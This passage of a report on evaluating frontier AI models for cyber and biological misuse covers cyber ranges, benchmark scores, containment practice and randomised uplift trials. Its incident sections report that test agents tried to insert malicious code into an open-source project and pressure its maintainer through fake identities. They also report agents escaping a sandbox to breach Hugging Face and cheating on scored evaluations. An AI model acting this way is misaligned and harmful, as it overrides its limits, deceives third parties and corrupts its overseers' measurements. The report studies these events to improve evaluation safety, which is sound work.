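That conclusion is right, but the result is still alarming when attackers already have a foothold, as insiders and criminals with stolen passwords do. If the same error was present in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, the foothold also doesn't seem to have been enough by itself, since the model failed every attempt.

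The missing security team is a more serious gap. Both of OpenAI's newer models usually finished in under two days, while Mandiant's median time before detection is 14 days, so a typical company might notice too late. But an AI agent that ignores alarms could be much more conspicuous than the intruders behind Mandiant's figure, which would make that figure a poor guide. A test with a responding security team would help show whether defenders would notice in time.

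The time a model takes also affects which attackers can use it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed the range in every finished run, but only GPT-6.2 Astra's median time fits Zhang's lowest tier, under a day. A table of success rates alone would not show this difference.

Zero Energy is now of little use for measuring the benefit of extra resources to the strongest models, because a model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs can't do better with more tokens or a human adviser. To measure the value of a resource, evaluators need a test that the model sometimes fails without it.

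### Real software as a target

Evaluators can also avoid planted flaws by testing models on software and hardware that people use. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) does this in FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which a model has to find unknown flaws in real systems. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whole attacks, including whether a model can recover after something goes wrong. A third set contains smaller tasks, some of which involve evading detection.

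In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three sets.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | No challenge solved | No challenge solved |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of the 22 smaller tasks at least once. That measure suits an attacker who can tolerate several failures, whereas an average success rate is more relevant to one who gets a single attempt.

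The FrontierCyber scores don't fall steadily as the challenges get harder. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Evaluators therefore can't use Irregular's difficulty labels to predict where a model will stop being useful to an attacker, though the labels may accurately describe what people find hard.

Real software is a realistic target, but finding a flaw in a product is only part of attacking the organisations that use it. The attacker must also reach a vulnerable copy and avoid the defenders. A simulated network includes more of the attack but may omit the peculiarities of real products. Irregular's flaw-finding challenges and the institute's ranges therefore cannot replace each other.

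### What happened when agents had internet access

Nearly every real attacker has internet access, which is a reason to include it in a cyber test. The institute used to provide it as standard in its tests, partly so that agents could download the tools they needed. In July 2026, some agents used it against people who had nothing to do with the test.

The AI Security Institute ran seven models on an existing cyber range and a new one to compare the two ranges. It did 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. The institute's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

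A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also contacted other people and left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. Some later agents found and used what it had left behind.

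The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. They stopped the runs and isolated the affected machines within about an hour. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. The institute acknowledged that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant.

The institute had given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from the sandbox. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, or forbidden them to use the access on real people. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended limits. The error doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because they behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

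Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. This proportion doesn't apply to ordinary use of Anthropic's products, because the test combined a difficult hacking task with open internet access and disabled safeguards. But dangerous actions were common enough under those conditions for evaluators to plan for them.

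The incident is a problem for anyone who wants a realistic test. A human criminal might well attack software that the target depends on, or deceive the person who maintains it. The agent tried this route, which a closed range would have left out. The evaluators had wanted to match a capable attacker's resources, but those resources included access to people who could become victims.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

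Evaluators therefore can't rely on a model to work out where the simulation ends. Telling it which systems are out of bounds is still worthwhile, since the July agents had received no such instruction, but such instructions can't be the only protection. In its follow-up to the incident, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

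### Realism and containment

In August the institute committed to making three changes before it resumed its riskiest cyber tests, and by 1 October it had made them with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. Evaluators now have to justify internet access for each test. The institute also said it was adding checks to make sure a model can solve each task by the intended route.

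The new network controls are meant to keep tests as realistic as possible. An evaluator might let an agent download a particular program but not message strangers. Or the evaluator could copy the program into the sandbox beforehand. Either approach gives the agent much of what an attacker would get from the internet, but only if the evaluator predicts what the agent will need. The evaluator might leave out an unusual tool or an obscure discussion of a software flaw.

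Evaluators can use simulated people in place of real ones. The AI Security Institute has since tested GPT-6 Astra in such simulations and found that it attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Nobody outside the test was at risk. The simulations can show whether a model will try to deceive a software maintainer, but whether it succeeds depends on how gullible the evaluator has made the simulated maintainer.

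Monitoring reduces realism less than the other changes do, because the agent can act freely until it does something out of bounds. But stopping the agent ends that part of the test. If the monitor interrupts every attempt to contact a real person, the evaluator learns that the agent tried but not whether it would have succeeded. That limitation is worth accepting when success would mean harming somebody.

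Removing internet access doesn't guarantee containment either. OpenAI had withheld it from the agents that broke into Hugging Face (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*). An August investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

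Unlike the institute's agents, which misused access they had been given, OpenAI's agents obtained a resource that the test was meant to exclude. The test settings no longer matched the resources the agents had. Evaluators need a record of what a model used before they can say which attacker a result represents.

Evaluators also need to check how the agent succeeded. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent gets the flag by exploiting a mistake in the test, the score may overstate its ability to attack a real network. The cheating may still reveal a useful hacking skill, so evaluators should examine what the agent did before discarding the run.

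Realism and containment conflict more for some resources than for others. Evaluators can increase the token budget, supply standard hacking programs or give the model a password without exposing anyone outside the sandbox, although a more capable agent may put more strain on the sandbox. Open internet access is riskier because it connects the agent to real systems and people. It makes sense to match the attacker's token budget, tools and passwords closely, and to use substitutes for the internet wherever they are good enough.

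### The European requirement

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers that sign the code agree that, where a risk involves deliberate misuse, they will elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misuse actors realistically could. The chapter's examples of methods include adjusting the computing available during a test, providing tools and scaffolds, and training the model further.

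This is a better standard than asking whether a test used a "reasonable" budget, because it ties the budget to a potential attacker. Under it, a company worried about well-funded criminals can't justify a small token cap just because the cap makes models easier to compare. The company could still publish the capped result to track progress, as the institute does, but it would need a test with a larger budget to assess the risk.

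The requirement is only as demanding as the developer's description of the attacker. A developer that considers only novices could comply with much less elicitation than one that also considers states. Deciding what is "realistic" is also difficult. The Princeton result suggests that skilled people could improve an agent considerably with little money, so a developer that looks only at attackers' budgets could set the standard too low.

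A company could match an attacker's elicitation, giving a model all the computing, tools and training the attacker might use, and still get a misleading result by starting the model in the wrong place or leaving out the defenders. Choices like these concern the situation in which the attacker uses the model, so evaluators have to base them on the threat model.

A developer can use substitutes for an attacker's resources to learn what the model could do with them, such as a local copy of public software in place of the open internet, or a simulated employee in place of a real one. But if a substitute is much worse than the original, the test no longer matches that attacker, even if the developer had good safety reasons for using it.

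## Measuring how much a model helps people

A model's performance in a sandbox can differ a lot from how much it helps people, especially in biology, where someone has to understand the model's advice and then act on it.

### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit participants who resemble the attacker in their threat model, at least in education and experience, and randomly divide them into groups. Every group gets the same task, time and ordinary resources, but one group also gets the AI model. The group without it is the control. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the model.

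Random assignment matters because people who chose to use the model might also be keener or better with computers. It works less well in a small trial, since one gifted person in a group of five can change the result. Careful researchers also don't tell graders which group produced each piece of work. They announce in advance which outcome is the main one, so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards.

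Most trials let the control group use the internet but block chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines, so they measure what AI as a whole adds, not what a new model adds to older ones. The task also has to be the right difficulty. If nearly everyone in the control group succeeds, the model can raise the success rate only slightly, and if nearly everyone in both groups fails, the trial may miss help that let people complete more of the task.

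Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed with the internet and 40 of 100 succeed with a model. Researchers could report a rise of 20 percentage points, or a risk ratio of 2, which means that the success rate doubled. They could also report an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so here they rise from 20/80 to 40/60, and the odds ratio is about 2.7. In general:

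Odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

In this formula, p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ is the control group's rate. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare in both groups, but an odds ratio above 1 can be much larger than the risk ratio when success is common. In that case, reading the odds ratio as "times more likely" exaggerates the effect.

A different 200 people would have produced a somewhat different estimate. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in 95% of repeated trials. For either kind of ratio, 1 means no difference, so an interval from 0.5 to 4 is compatible with the model halving the figure, leaving it unchanged or quadrupling it. A trial that reports "no significant effect" with such a wide interval does not show that the model is useless.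 The trial probably had too little statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity the researchers are estimating, or the direction of the effect.

### Two early trials

RAND and OpenAI both published biological uplift studies in January 2024. Participants in both studies planned or answered questions but did no laboratory work.

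In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest describe RAND's exercise. Twelve teams of three played malicious groups planning a biological attack. They had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Four teams had only the internet. The other eight also had one of two AI models, with four teams using each model. Experts then scored the plans for feasibility.

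Teams with one of the models scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the plans had flaws that made success very unlikely. Although 36 people took part, the study compared only 12 plans, so it could have detected only a very large effect. The participants also used ordinary versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so people using them without safeguards might have done better.

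OpenAI individually tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that refused fewer requests. Participants answered questions about the stages of a biological attack, and OpenAI scored the answers out of ten for accuracy and completeness. GPT-4 raised the experts' average scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' by 0.25 and 0.41.

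OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant, but that depended on a correction for making multiple comparisons. By the usual standard, a comparison has a 5% chance of looking significant when there is no real effect, so a team that makes 20 comparisons should expect about one false alarm. Because OpenAI had compared several measures at several stages, it used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons and so sets a stricter threshold for each one. OpenAI acknowledged that the experts' gain in overall accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome tested. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies, argued that the correction was too strict and that the results were worrying.

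Marcus had a point, because the Bonferroni correction is especially strict when the outcomes are related, as accuracy and completeness are, and in a safety study a missed effect may be worse than a false alarm. But dropping the correction after seeing the results would also have been wrong, because researchers who measure enough things can usually find one that reaches statistical significance. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by naming a single main outcome beforehand. The choice of correction doesn't change the estimated gain, which was less than one point out of ten.

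### Novices working at a computer

More recent trials of written work have found larger effects. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues, a team led from Scale AI and SecureBio, published a study in which novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices had no laboratory, and the problems didn't require one. Participants working without AI could search the internet but not use AI summaries. Those working with AI could also use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

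With the models, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with the models, which is still a big improvement.

The interval is far from 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the study has other weaknesses. Only ten people, none with a science background, did the written questions. They alternated between working with and without the models, in a fixed rather than random order. Alternating lets researchers compare each person with themselves, but the result still depends heavily on ten individuals. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did the programming tasks, usually one each. Most people doing the written tasks earned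 an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they may have had little reason to persist with a hard question when working without a model.

The models gave no advantage on one of the eight problem sets, where participants with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. Participants had received the published paper that explained the method behind this set. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this let them read about the method instead of having to search for it. If so, the models helped on other tasks partly by providing the right source, and an attacker who already had that source would gain less. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set and some models refused to help.

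On the virology benchmark VCT, novices using AI models scored 28%, while experts without AI scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more time. Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, for example by 49% to 25% on a molecular biology test. Participants who relied more on the models tended to do better, so a study of inexperienced users can understate how much the same model would help a more practised user.

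The other widely quoted result comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on the institute's tests of models released up to October 2025. Non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for a virology task. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute judges protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing.

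The institute doesn't say how many people took part or how many succeeded without a model. The second omission matters because the same odds ratio can describe very different changes:

| Success rate with the internet alone | Success rate at 4.7 times the odds | Increase in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4 times |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 times |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that models made it "almost five times more likely" that a non-expert could write a feasible protocol. That figure would be roughly right only if hardly anyone in the control group had succeeded. The article also said that AISI had tested the capability in a real laboratory, but AISI compared the two groups on how well they wrote protocols. It tried selected protocols in a laboratory to check its scoring.

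### Trials in system cards

AI companies usually publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, includes a trial with people who had doctoral-level training in biology but no background in biological weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task, and those with a model could also use search and research tools. Anthropic had removed the safeguards from Mythos Preview to avoid refusals. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

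| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group with only the internet. But the control group had just six people, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The comparison between models is also unreliable. Participants with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than those with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

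Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. One critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure, so a protocol with four would fail just like one with six. Reducing the number from six to four would matter more to a reader who could find and fix the remaining mistakes.

Anthropic's other human tests often lacked a control group. In one exercise with Mythos Preview, ten biologists wrote plans for catastrophic scenarios, and graders found no plan that both showed high uplift and was likely to succeed. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic asked five teams of three non-experts to develop such scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages and the least during acquisition and production. People may misjudge how much a model helps them. Experts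 who tested Mythos Preview said it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that users may simply fail to notice mistakes outside their own field.

The Mythos 5 card reports that non-experts with the model did significantly better in chemistry tests than a control group with only the internet. Its most striking result came from a defensive exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in AI models, and two of the three teams led by generalists outperformed all three led by specialists in the subject. Graders estimated that the work, which took the teams 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. No team tried it without AI, so this time saving is an expert guess.

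Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five teams for Mythos 5.1, and this time the specialists did slightly better. The graders still couldn't reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', which supports the idea that the model makes up for missing expertise. But the change in ranking shows that the order of five or six teams is weak evidence. Seven of nine participants also rated the task impossible without the model, but this is again only their opinion, since no group worked without the model for comparison.

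Based on its capability assessments, Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the actor could not find anywhere else. That may be a sensible conclusion for a company deciding on safeguards, but it is an overall judgement about the model, not the measured difference between groups that "uplift" refers to in a trial.

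### A trial of hacking

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues carried out a randomised trial for the AI Security Institute at RAND (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three complete attack chains on test systems. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest had no AI. Participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, some of whom had a cybersecurity background.

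Most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so the trial provided little evidence on whether the models helped there. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not significant. It also compares only people who finished, and the models may have changed who finished.

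The models helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning the AI gave them some basic skills or the motivation to keep going. Safeguards probably reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times.

The results were soon out of date. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which were publicly available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no real cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. People in the original trial had eight hours and nearly always failed the harder challenges.

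This follow-up didn't compare groups of people, so it doesn't estimate uplift in the same sense. It does show that a trial with chatbots can badly underestimate how much agents will help people. A person with a chatbot has to understand its advice and carry it out, while someone with an agent may only need to install it and ask.

### Results from the laboratory

In a biology laboratory, the person still has to do the work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria. The researchers provided all the equipment and materials. Five participants could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. They worked separately, but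 an expert helped anyone who got stuck.

Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt. That makes four with o1 and two without, although the paper reports three for the control group. With either figure, the trial is too small to separate o1's effect from differences among the ten people. The expert help also gave the control group a resource that the trial was supposed to withhold.

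Romero-Severson and colleagues found that their task was too easy to reveal much, because most people could do it without AI. They recommend dividing a procedure into segments that everyone can attempt, even after failing an earlier one. They also argue that uplift studies should aim for detailed observation instead of statistical significance, because people vary so much. Observation did reveal useful problems. During preparations, for example, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. But close observation of ten people can't establish how much a model helps on average, and a policy that depends on the size of the effect needs a larger trial.

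In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe a randomized trial they ran from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model a process in virology.

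Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory, a choice of materials, safety training and four hours of training in using AI models. The group with AI could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Neither group received instructions for the experiments or lessons in using the equipment. Participants could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging and prohibited study outside the sessions. But participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as an attacker without either would.

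The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people with AI and five without it did. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
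| Cell-culture task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell-culture task, participants with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this favourable to AI if the models actually made no difference. By the usual 5% standard, only the last row is significant. That result is weaker evidence than it looks because the analysis leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the people who remain may no longer be comparable across groups. It is also one of several secondary results, so it has the same problem as OpenAI's multiple comparisons.

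The trial had little statistical power because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value, under the statistical model) from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tracked 22 steps within the four tasks that followed a basic skills test. For 21 of these steps, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the control group. The models seem to have helped people start and make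 progress, even though no more people in the AI group finished the tasks.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The AI group requested materials sooner, but the models often recommended the wrong ones, and both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

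In the cell-culture task, participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful. But UK AISI says that in its internal laboratory studies, novices who used a model more were more likely to succeed. Neither result shows whether using a model more helps, because people who are more engaged may also ask more questions. The institute also says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, but measuring uplift requires a control group. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, more than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture without a model.

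The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the researchers say funders had no authority over the design. They registered the main outcome beforehand, and the people assessing the work didn't know who had used AI. The researchers lowered the standard for success on one core task after the trial ended, but they didn't yet know who was in which group, so they could not have done it to favour either one.

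### Why the written and laboratory results differ

The written trials found large effects, while the laboratory trials found small or uncertain ones. Better models probably don't explain the difference between Zhang and colleagues' results and Hong and colleagues', because both teams gave people o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Safeguards don't explain it either, since Hong and colleagues had switched the classifiers off.

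Some of the apparent gap comes from comparing different statistics. The AI Security Institute's 4.7 is an odds ratio, while the laboratory trial's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. If half of the institute's control group wrote a feasible protocol, AI raised the success rate by a factor of about 1.6, well within the laboratory trial's interval. If 5% did, AI raised it fourfold, well outside that interval. Without the control group's success rate, which is missing, nobody can say how far apart the two results are.

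Written tests also let people submit the model's work as their own, and Zhang and colleagues found signs that answers often contained model-written text. A person could score higher this way without understanding the answer, but in a laboratory they would have to act on it. Part of the difference may therefore be tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations convey some practical skills better than text, which would explain why both groups found videos so useful.

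But the models' advice was also sometimes wrong. Participants in the laboratory trial struggled with the DNA task partly because the models gave them incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. Such errors could have stopped even someone with excellent practical skills. The main outcome required people to complete three tasks, so poor advice on one could make them fail even if the advice on the other two was good.

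The results are easier to reconcile if models mostly help beginners at the start of a task. In the laboratory, people with AI began the tasks and got through the early steps more often than people without it. In the cyber trial, novices gained most on the first questions. Writing a protocol is an early step in laboratory work, so a model could greatly improve the protocol while barely changing whether anyone finishes the experiment.

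The written results therefore can't show that novices would succeed in a laboratory. The practical help from AI could still be substantial, because the intervals in the laboratory results are wide enough to include a large effect. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Neither laboratory trial tested trained biologists, who may be better at noticing a model's mistakes.

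Both laboratory trials also used models that are now more than a year old. The laboratory results may not go out of date as quickly as the cyber results did, because a chatbot can't do the physical work itself. But newer models could reduce the errors that held people back in 2025, which might help more novices finish even if their practical skills were no better.

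## Whether trial participants can stand in for real attackers

Nobody can recruit terrorists or criminal hackers for an uplift study. Researchers instead give students, company staff or biologists a safer task in a supervised setting, so critics doubt that the results apply to real attackers. Some of the best-informed criticism comes from people who run these studies. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. (RCTs are randomised controlled trials.) The interviews covered 16 studies, seven of which concerned deliberate misuse. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews may miss problems with companies' internal trials.

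### Novices, teams and experts

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices worked alone for the equivalent of about four weeks full-time. A real group of attackers might have trained biologists, a budget and a year or more. Some critics conclude that the trial studied the wrong people. They expect experts to get dangerous help from a model before novices do, in which case a trial of novices would detect uplift only after experts could already get it.

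The evidence is mixed on whether models help experts or novices more. In OpenAI's 2024 study, GPT-4 raised biologists' scores more than students', perhaps because the biologists' version refused less often. In RAND's hacking trial, AI helped novices more than technical participants on the easiest attack. Experts may have less to gain because they already know much of what a model could tell them. But Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can also ask precise questions and reject bad suggestions, while novices may not recognise a wrong answer. A trial of novices therefore can't show whether the same model would help trained people more or less.

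Participants may also be novices at using AI. The interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used AI would probably show little uplift but might succeed after six months of practice. Even after the training in Hong and colleagues' trial, the people with AI ranged in total use from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% of them never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. An attacker with months to prepare could become more skilled than these participants. But people who uploaded more pictures were no more successful at growing cells, so using the models more may not have been enough.

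### Motive and selection

Volunteers also lack an attacker's reasons to persist. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues point out that threat models often involve highly motivated people. They recommend paying participants a suitable hourly rate plus bonuses for reaching milestones.

Hong and colleagues paid participants an hourly rate and a completion bonus, and participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. They were reliable, but an attacker might also spend every evening working out why an experiment had failed, and the trial's rules prohibited participants from doing that.

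Amazon's researchers gave participants a profile of the attacker. The profile may help participants plan from the attacker's point of view, but it can't make them as committed as the attacker or as afraid of arrest.

Stronger motivation could increase or reduce measured uplift, because a determined person would work harder both with and without the model. Paskov and colleagues warn that bonuses may tempt people in the control group to use AI secretly.

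Convenience also affects who takes part. McCaslin and colleagues report that some organisations may have to test their own employees or people with security clearance. An AI company's staff may be more technically skilled than many attackers, and people with clearance may know more about the subject. McCaslin and colleagues advise researchers to record participants' education, scientific background and experience with AI. This helps readers see how the sample differs from the attacker, but it doesn't remove the difference.

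### Averages and the most able participants

A trial usually reports an average effect, but an attack needs only one person or group to succeed. Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour rather than averages. Gupta and colleagues, the Amazon team, looked for material uplift by comparing groups' average scores, so a few outstanding plans among dozens of poor ones might not have changed the result.

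The best argument for using averages is that researchers usually can't tell which individuals a model helped. They see how a person does with the model or without it, but not both on the same task. Someone who succeeds with AI might have succeeded without it, as five people in the laboratory trial did using only the internet. Looking only at the best performers would give the model credit for their talent.

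Researchers can still check whether a model helps some kinds of people more than others. Hong and colleagues did this for one task, cell culture, comparing people by reasoning ability and by experience with biology and AI, and found no clear differences in how much the models helped. But a trial of 153 people could easily miss such a difference. The researchers could not repeat the check on the three core tasks, where the most able participants would have mattered most, because too few people completed them.

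### What a null result can rule out

Trials are often small because of cost, and McCaslin and colleagues urge researchers to be clear about which effects a small trial could and could not detect. Even 153 people can be too few, as Hong and colleagues found. They had calculated that about 75 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected, but far fewer people finished than they had assumed. Outside experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated how many would finish, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it.

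A null result from such a trial doesn't rule out an effect, but it can be informative if the researchers report a range of plausible effect sizes. Hong and colleagues' combined analysis of all five tasks suggests that the models are unlikely to have multiplied success on a typical task by more than about 2.6. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommends estimating the size of an effect in this way instead of only testing whether there is one.

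Romero-Severson and colleagues see less need for statistical power. They argue that regulators don't currently need a single "go/no-go" answer from uplift studies, so a detailed description of how people use AI is more valuable. But companies already use uplift studies when making release decisions. Amazon, for example, drew on its results when deciding on protections and deployment. It could not have determined from a description of people's behaviour whether its model had crossed a threshold.

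### AI in the comparison group

One interviewee expects cheating to be a bigger problem in uplift studies than in drug trials, because people in an internet-only group can open a chatbot at home, while people in a drug trial usually can't get the drug for themselves. Even people who follow the rules may get help from AI, since search engines now include it and more web pages contain AI-written text. McCaslin and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to recreate the internet of 2023, which Anthropic used as its baseline. If the internet-only group gets some of the same help from AI, uplift will look smaller than it is.

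Researchers can block much of this help. Hong and colleagues blocked it on both the devices and the network, and kept the two groups in separate spaces. In a survey at the end, four of the 76 people in the internet-only group said they had occasionally used AI. Excluding those four didn't change the conclusions. Others may have used AI without admitting it, though, and no filter can remove every AI-written page. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest an amnesty after the trial, so that people can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay.

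A group without AI may also become unrealistic as more people rely on AI. *Cyborg evals*, an online proposal for a new kind of uplift study, cites a February 2026 update from METR on its research with software developers. In that update, 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed had held back some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI would have helped most with those tasks, the study would have underestimated AI's effect.

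The proposal is to compare people using current AI with people using the next generation. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the result would show what a new model adds. But because the baseline moves with each generation, small increases could add up to a large one that no single comparison would show. One interviewee calls this the "boiling frog" problem.

### Models that change during and after a trial

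Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to their trial in August 2025, after their release. The trial therefore measured the effect of a changing set of models, and the results didn't appear until February 2026.

Developers can also change a model without telling anyone. While planning a cyber study, one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests under the same name. Access to a fixed version would solve this problem, but the researchers would then be testing an increasingly outdated model.

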